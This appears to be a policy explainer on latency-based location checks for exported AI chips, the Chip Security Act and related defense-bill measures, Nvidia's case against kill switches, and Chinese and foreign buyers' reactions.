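If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 750 kilometers away, so it can't be in mainland China, which is more than 1,800 kilometers from the city. Relaying the message through another machine only adds delay, which makes the chip seem farther away. To cheat, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and answer from a machine in Malaysia.

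The method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET figure cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to tell apart two data centers in the same city.

CSET concluded that location checks would produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, at a feasible but not trivial price. It compared pings with physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. But CSET also found significant shortcomings that it thinks have received too little attention, including that a ping doesn't stop a chip that fails to respond, so someone still has to look for it.

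### What Congress may require

Congress is close to requiring location checks, but not licenses that chips need in order to run. (The bills do deal with export licenses, which are legal permissions to ship a product and have no effect on how it works.)

Three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment may become law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item posted by Senator Banks's office, reported the plan in July. By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for the chip measures for the first time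 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed.

In May, the Senate unanimously passed a separate fourth bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program* (2026).

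| Bill | Main effect | Status on December 4, 2026 | Location checks? | License needed to run a chip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Requires a way to verify whether exported AI chips have been diverted | Leaders agreed to add it to the defense bill | Yes, but inspections can count | No |
| AI Overwatch Act | Bars sales of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months | Leaders agreed to add it to the defense bill | No | No |
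| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment | Leaders agreed to add it to the defense bill | No | No |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Rewards and protects people who report export violations | Passed by the Senate, waiting in the House | No | No |

The final text could still change, and the administration hasn't been pressing for all of this. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place," according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). But in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*, the bill's sponsors present it as part of President Trump's own AI Action Plan.

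That committee approved the Chip Security Act on March 26, 2026. WTFVote's bill tracker page, *Chip Security Act*, lists the vote as 42 to 0, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over the alleged diversion of Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

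The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require exported AI chips to have a security mechanism that can reliably verify whether somebody has diverted them. Either pings or periodic on-site audits would qualify. Companies would have to report chips they can't account for and any signs of tampering. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can hide the evidence. The Malaysian case supports this, since the smuggler left the chips in place until the inspectors had seen them.

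Stronger mechanisms could take much longer. The Commerce Department would have two years to assess them, and up to two more to require those it considers appropriate. If the act becomes law this month, the department might not require them until December 2030. By then, chips exported today will probably be too old for the most advanced work.

### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia set out its objection in August 2025 in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a post by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr. Its GPUs are used in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, and Nvidia argues that a built-in way to disable them would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors." It says good security uses several safeguards so that no single flaw can bring down a system, whereas a kill switch creates a single point of failure.

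The post's historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in 1993. The government would have kept a way to read the encrypted messages. Security researchers found fundamental flaws in the design, and the government's access made users trust the chip less.

Nvidia is right about the single point of failure, at least for licenses. Anyone who kept the issuer's servers offline until the stored licenses ran out would stop every chip that depended on them. A government could also try to order a shutdown, much as the FBI sought an order for Apple's signature. Nvidia's list of uses is weaker evidence, because lawmakers could limit a license requirement to large data center chips, which would leave out most scanners, radar systems and cars.

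The post also rejects comparisons with phone features such as "find my phone" and "remote wipe," because the user controls those and can leave them off. That distinction is fair, but it doesn't apply to Apple's firmware signing, which iPhone owners can't turn off. Hundreds of millions of people buy iPhones anyway. A better reply for Nvidia would be that a working phone keeps working when Apple refuses to sign firmware for it.

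Supporters of the Chip Security Act answer that it doesn't require a kill switch. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism." If that clause is in the final law, Nvidia's best argument barely applies to this bill, because when a location server fails, the regulator can't locate some chips for a while, but the chips keep working. The argument still applies to the license designs that CNAS and Petrie have proposed, and to any later law that adopts one.

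Critics have also doubted that tracking would work. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argued in 2025 that the bill didn't fit the way companies build, deploy and move chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, has since said Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to questions about his account.

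Nvidia's conduct now supports Foster. On November 30, the company announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips to use Fleet Intelligence. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool estimates location partly from communication delays. Nvidia gave no start date. The requirement is a condition of doing business, and the chip doesn't enforce it, so it's compatible with the company's position on kill switches. It also does little about a buyer who agrees to the terms, then unplugs the chips and ships them elsewhere.

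### China's questions and other countries' buyers

Chinese regulators were suspicious of Nvidia's chips before any tracking law existed. In July 2025, the US government allowed Nvidia to sell the H20, one of its less powerful AI chips, to China again. China's Cyberspace Administration then summoned the company to explain whether the chip had a backdoor, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reported that the regulators were concerned about possible "tracking and positioning" capabilities. In a post published in both Chinese and English, Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

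US proposals for tracking gave the regulators an obvious reason to ask, but the regulators may also have had other reasons. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) notes that Beijing can support its own industry by approving imports selectively or by making buyers take Chinese chips as well. A government with that aim benefits from doubts about American chips, whether or not the doubts are justified. China also denounced all three measures planned for the defense bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

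Lost sales outside China are a stronger argument against chip controls than lost sales in China, many of which the controls exist to prevent. A hospital system in Brazil or a state-backed data center in the Persian Gulf might reasonably refuse to depend on hardware that US officials could stop by withholding a license. The buyer would have to trust every US government that holds office while the chips are in use. If enough buyers chose Chinese chips for this reason, the United States would lose both sales and influence over how those buyers use AI.

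Supporters think verification would have the opposite effect. According to the CAIS Action Fund, regulators who can't tell where chips go must either restrict exports broadly, which sends buyers to Chinese suppliers, or allow more exports and accept more smuggling. If buyers can prove where their chips are, the government can approve sales it would otherwise block.

A little evidence for this comes from people who sell the chips. The new US rules on remote access require an export license for advanced chips going to Malaysia and four other countries. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a hub in Malaysia, complained that honest customers now face another layer of compliance. But he said his company would "by all means" adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped it win approval, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.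 This is only one executive's view of software that reports a chip's location. Nobody has yet tried to sell overseas customers an AI chip that stops working when a US-approved license runs out.
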